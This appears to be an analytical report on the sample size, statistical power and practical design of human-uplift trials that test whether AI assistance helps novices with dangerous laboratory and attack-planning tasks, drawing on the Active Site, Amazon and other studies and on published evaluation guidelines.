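Whether the shorter trial has more power depends on when people succeed. Suppose that after 148 hours, 20% of controls and 40% of the AI arm have succeeded. With 153 people, the longer trial has about 79% power on a two-sided test. The table shows the shorter trial's power under three assumptions about how successes accumulate over time.

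| How success rises with hours | Success at 74 hours, without AI → with AI | Power with 306 people |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly in the first half | 16% → 32% | 92% |
| In proportion to the hours | 10% → 20% | 70% |
| With the square of the hours | 5% → 10% | 38% |

If AI doubles the success rate throughout, the two designs have equal power when 60% of the successes come in the first half. If the budget is capped at $1.9 million, the team can afford only 252 people at 74 hours, and that share rises to 70%.

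Active Site's tasks probably fell short of both figures. Its published averages imply that participants who succeeded at cell culture did so very roughly halfway through the trial, and they couldn't attempt virus production until they had. A 74-hour trial would also have ended before the RNA task opened at session 23. When the work consists of sequential steps, halving the hours to double the number of participants is usually a mistake.

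### Finding the base rate first

Active Site planned for 18.8% of controls to finish, and 6.6% did. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* suggests larger pilot studies as one remedy.

A pilot with 50 controls would probably have exposed the mistake. At the true rate, about three of them would have finished, giving a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 16%, which excludes 18.8%. But that interval is too wide to determine how many people to recruit, because detecting a doubling with 80% power takes about 108 people per arm at a base rate of 16% and more than 1,100 at 2%. The pilot would also have to run for the full eight weeks and would cost about $235,000 in the example budget.

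A cheaper option is to recruit in batches and treat the first batch as the pilot. The researchers look at the overall success rate without separating the arms, then decide how many more people they need. Because they haven't seen which arm is ahead, this hardly affects the risk of a false positive. However, the whole trial takes longer, and Active Site couldn't use this approach because it randomised everyone in a single batch.

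One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested using AI agents as extra pilot participants. Agents could find unclear instructions and loopholes in a task within hours. They couldn't show how often a beginner would contaminate a sample, so they are much more useful for piloting computer-based trials than laboratory ones.

### Getting more from each participant

Counting partial progress can reduce the number of participants a trial needs more than any other change to the analysis. Suppose 5% of controls finish a task and 20% reach an intermediate step. If AI doubles the share who finish, a trial needs 432 people per arm to detect the effect. Using the intermediate step as the endpoint requires fewer people if AI raises the share who reach it by at least about 40%, from 20% to about 28%.

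Reaching an intermediate step may not matter, because AI might help people start a project that they still can't finish, and a safety evaluator mostly cares about finishing. The choice of step also matters. Active Site put its milestones late in each task, so the milestones couldn't distinguish people who had made good early progress from people who had made almost none. Naming the step in advance as the primary endpoint would avoid one weakness of Active Site's pooled analysis, which was post hoc.

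Adjusting for baseline skill poses very little risk to validity, but it reduces the required sample less than designers might hope. Adjusting for a predictor as strong as reasoning score was for cell culture in Active Site's trial would cut the required sample by about 10% when 60% of people succeed, but by only about 2% when 6% do, because almost everyone then fails whatever their score. METR's developer trial gained much more from adjustment because it measured how long tasks took, and developers had forecast the time for each one.

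Researchers have to measure the skill before assignment and name the adjustment in advance. Otherwise, they could pick whichever adjustment gives the result they want. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends balancing the arms on AI experience and subject knowledge when a trial has fewer than 500 people. Active Site balanced its arms only on whether people preferred the morning or afternoon session, and it did so because of space constraints.

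Repeated measurement helps when the outcome is a score. If each person takes m tests and any two of their scores have a correlation of r, averaging the tests multiplies the variance by:

(1 + (m − 1) × r) / m

Averaging eight weekly tests whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with each other would reduce the variance to about 56% of a single test's, so the trial would need about 44% fewer people. *Bloom* (2025), a 54-person trial of an AI system for changing behaviour, relied partly on repeated measurement and notes that its model gains efficiency from daily observations. But a weekly test measures skill at the test, and taking it may teach people something. Researchers also can't repeatedly measure an outcome that happens only once, such as finishing a project.

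### Keeping people until the end

In a run-in period, all participants attend for a week or so, and then researchers randomly assign only those who are still attending. People who leave during the run-in can't unbalance the arms because they haven't been assigned to one.

Counting dropouts as failures raised the number of people Active Site needed from 150 to about 214. If a run-in had screened out half of the people who later fell short, the trial would have needed to assign about 180 people and recruit about 196, a modest saving in recruitment. The run-in would also give researchers time to test everyone's baseline skill.

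The results of a trial with a run-in apply only to people who persist. This may be an advantage in a misuse trial, because a determined attacker wouldn't give up in the first week. It is a serious drawback in a trial of professionals, because a week without AI would drive away the heavy users who are already hard to keep under METR's redesign options. And if participants practise the real task without AI during the run-in, they may need the AI less afterwards.

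Completion bonuses can save more than they cost. Suppose an extra $1,000 for finishing cut dropout from 16% to 8%. Active Site would then have needed about 177 people instead of 214, saving $174,000 in the example budget, while the extra bonuses would have cost about $163,000. This assumes that the people who stayed for the money would succeed as often as everyone else. If they had already given up on the tasks, an intention-to-treat analysis would count them as failures whether or not they stayed, so the bonus would reduce dropout without increasing power.

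Paying participants for results might keep them trying. McCaslin and colleagues suggest combining hourly pay with bonuses for reaching milestones, because the attackers that participants represent would be highly motivated. They also warn that such bonuses may tempt people to break the rules. The bonuses are meant to make the effect of AI assistance easier to detect, but they would shrink the measured effect if enough people in the control group used a chatbot at home to earn more.

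### Stopping early or recruiting more widely

An interim analysis is a look at the results before the trial ends, usually with a rule for stopping if the answer is already clear. Testing at the 5% level halfway through and again at the end raises the risk of a false positive to about 8%. A common solution is to require a p-value below about 0.005 at the halfway point, which leaves the final threshold at about 0.048 and barely reduces power.

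Stopping early would have been of little use to Active Site, since everyone started together and few people could have finished the core tasks by the halfway point. With two batches, stopping after the first would have saved about $360,000 in the example budget, less than a fifth of the total, because the fixed costs would already have been paid.

Stopping a safety trial early because AI seems to make no difference is also risky. The smaller sample widens the confidence interval, so a trial that was planned with adequate power can end with an underpowered null result.

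Monitoring for problems is a better use of interim data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends tracking dropout in each arm while the trial runs and setting thresholds in advance for pausing or stopping it. The guidelines also recommend exit interviews with people who withdraw, a cheap way to learn whether the arms are losing different kinds of people.

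Some effects are too small for any single laboratory to detect at a reasonable cost. At Active Site's base rate, detecting a doubling of the odds takes more than 620 people. In the example budget, four separate trials of Active Site's size would cost $7.6 million, while one trial with 620 people would cost $4.1 million. A joint trial at several sites would cost between these two amounts because each site needs its own laboratory.

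Pooling works only if the sites use the same tasks, endpoints and AI models at about the same time. Some of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed proposed shared task libraries for this reason, and one saw "huge economies of scale". Researchers can't simply pool the existing trials, because RAND scored written plans while Active Site counted how many participants finished, and the models they used were released about two years apart.

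Righetti also raises the possibility of a continuous trial, which keeps recruiting people and observes how they perform as new models come out. It would spread fixed costs over years and keep an experienced team together. But if it enrolled ten people per arm each month, it would take eight months to reach the 79 per arm needed to detect a rise from 20% to 40%, and agents' task horizons could more than triple in that time. Such a trial could show a trend across generations of AI, but would rarely have enough people to judge any one model.

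Comparing new AI users with controls from earlier years would increase the sample size, but random assignment would no longer protect the comparison from changes over time in search engines and in people's familiarity with AI.

### Two standards for how large a trial should be

The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their interviews ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three had more than 1,000. The interviewees said that speed and rigour conflict, because a careful study of a long task can take months or years, and by then the AI, and even the question worth asking, may have changed. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence of how companies handle this conflict internally.

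*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, published in May 2026, sets a strict significance threshold of 0.005. At 90% power, this requires about twice as many people as the one-sided 0.05 test that Active Site planned, so Active Site's trial would have needed about 290 participants instead of 150. When there is no good evidence about the likely effect, the guidelines recommend planning for one of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Even at 80% power, detecting an effect of that size at the 0.005 threshold requires about 330 to 590 people in total.

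According to the guidelines, some teams will find these demands challenging, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. The guidelines still rule out meeting only some of the demands, on the ground that strength in one area can't make up for a gap in another.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* treats missed dangers as a greater concern than false alarms, as OpenAI did in 2024. It recommends 95% power at the ordinary 0.05 threshold, with only lenient corrections for multiple tests. Detecting a given effect with 95% power takes about two-thirds more people than with the usual 80%.

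The choice of effect size changes the required sample size far more than the choice of threshold does. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* gives a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern. At Active Site's base rate of 6.6%, a trial needs about 53 people per arm for 95% power to detect a fivefold rise, so by this standard Active Site's trial was large enough. Detecting a doubling with the same power takes about 526 per arm. If AI makes no difference, showing that it doesn't double the success rate takes roughly 360 per arm, even at the lower power of 80%.

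A fivefold threshold seems too high for this kind of task. A rise from 6.6% to 30% would count as too small to worry about, even though it would mean 23 more successes for every 100 people who tried. Agreement between developers and governments on the smallest effect that matters would do more to settle the argument about sample size than debating p-values.

In the meantime, researchers can at least state what size of effect their study has the power to detect, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend in an appendix to their reporting standard, STREAM. This takes almost no extra work. *Bloom*, for example, reports that with 54 people, it could detect a difference between its two groups of about 0.78 standard deviations or more.

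AI companies often publish trial results without the sample size. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* lists nine public tests of whether AI helps people with harmful tasks, and four give no sample size. One of the four is in Anthropic's safety report (system card) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. People who drafted attack plans with Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as people without AI, a statistically significant difference. Those with Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high, which was not significant. Without the sample size, readers can't tell whether the Sonnet 4 result fell short of significance because the effect was small or because the trial had too few people.

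### Fitting trials around releases

Companies have kept trials short partly by testing plans instead of physical work. Participants in Amazon's 2026 trial (Gupta et al.) each worked for one or two days, for a total of about 700 participant-days, while Active Site's participants attended about 5,700 half-day sessions. Retesting a model before deployment, as Amazon did, would be much harder with an eight-week trial.

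Short sessions moved much of the cost to recruitment and scoring. Amazon invited more than 7,000 people to find 527 suitable participants, who wrote about 700 plans. At least four experts scored each plan, for a total of at least 2,800 or so ratings. Gupta and colleagues call the scoring a significant expense and suggest that AI could score the plans first, with experts checking the results.

Because the schedule was brief, the design also had no group that revised its plans without AI. One group wrote plans without AI on the first day and revised them with AI on the second, so any improvement on the second day may come partly from the extra day of work. Amazon's rule reduced this problem by also requiring a significant effect among people who wrote plans from scratch.

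Righetti doesn't think companies can run a long trial for every release. He proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year, each testing several models, and relying on benchmarks in between. The trials would show how well benchmark scores predict what people can do. If a trial revealed a problem, the developer would tighten the safeguards on models already in use.

He says that the plan fails under any of three conditions:

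- The developer can't undo the release. Once a company publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it can't add safeguards to the copies.
- The possible harm between trials is intolerable, even if it is unlikely.
- The gap until the next trial is too long.

The last condition is difficult to avoid at the current pace. Suppose a trial starts every six months and each takes 237 days from first session to publication, as Active Site's did. The newest published result would concern models that were available eight to fourteen months earlier. If task horizons doubled every 131 days, they would grow about ninefold in fourteen months. Publishing within a month of the last session would cut this lag to three to nine months without shortening the trial.

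Staffing is the other difficulty. If each trial occupies four people for more than a year, running two trials a year would require at least eight people with skills that Righetti already considers scarce.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes filling the gaps with a statistical model that predicts a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running a human trial when the prediction crosses a threshold. The idea is sensible, but the statistical model needs data from many past trials. Two trials a year would produce six in three years, and six trials as imprecise as Active Site's would not be enough to identify which benchmarks predict uplift.

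Old transcripts may be more useful in the short term. Researchers could use them to check each new model's advice within days, much as Rodriguez and colleagues did with Active Site's transcripts. These checks can indicate when an old null result no longer applies and a new trial is worth the money, but they can't show what a participant would have done with better advice.

Safeguards take time to build, so a company can't immediately fix a problem that a trial finds. Righetti believes that recent filters for dangerous chemical and biological questions probably took teams of engineers months to develop. He therefore urges companies to have safeguards ready before a trial shows that they need them.
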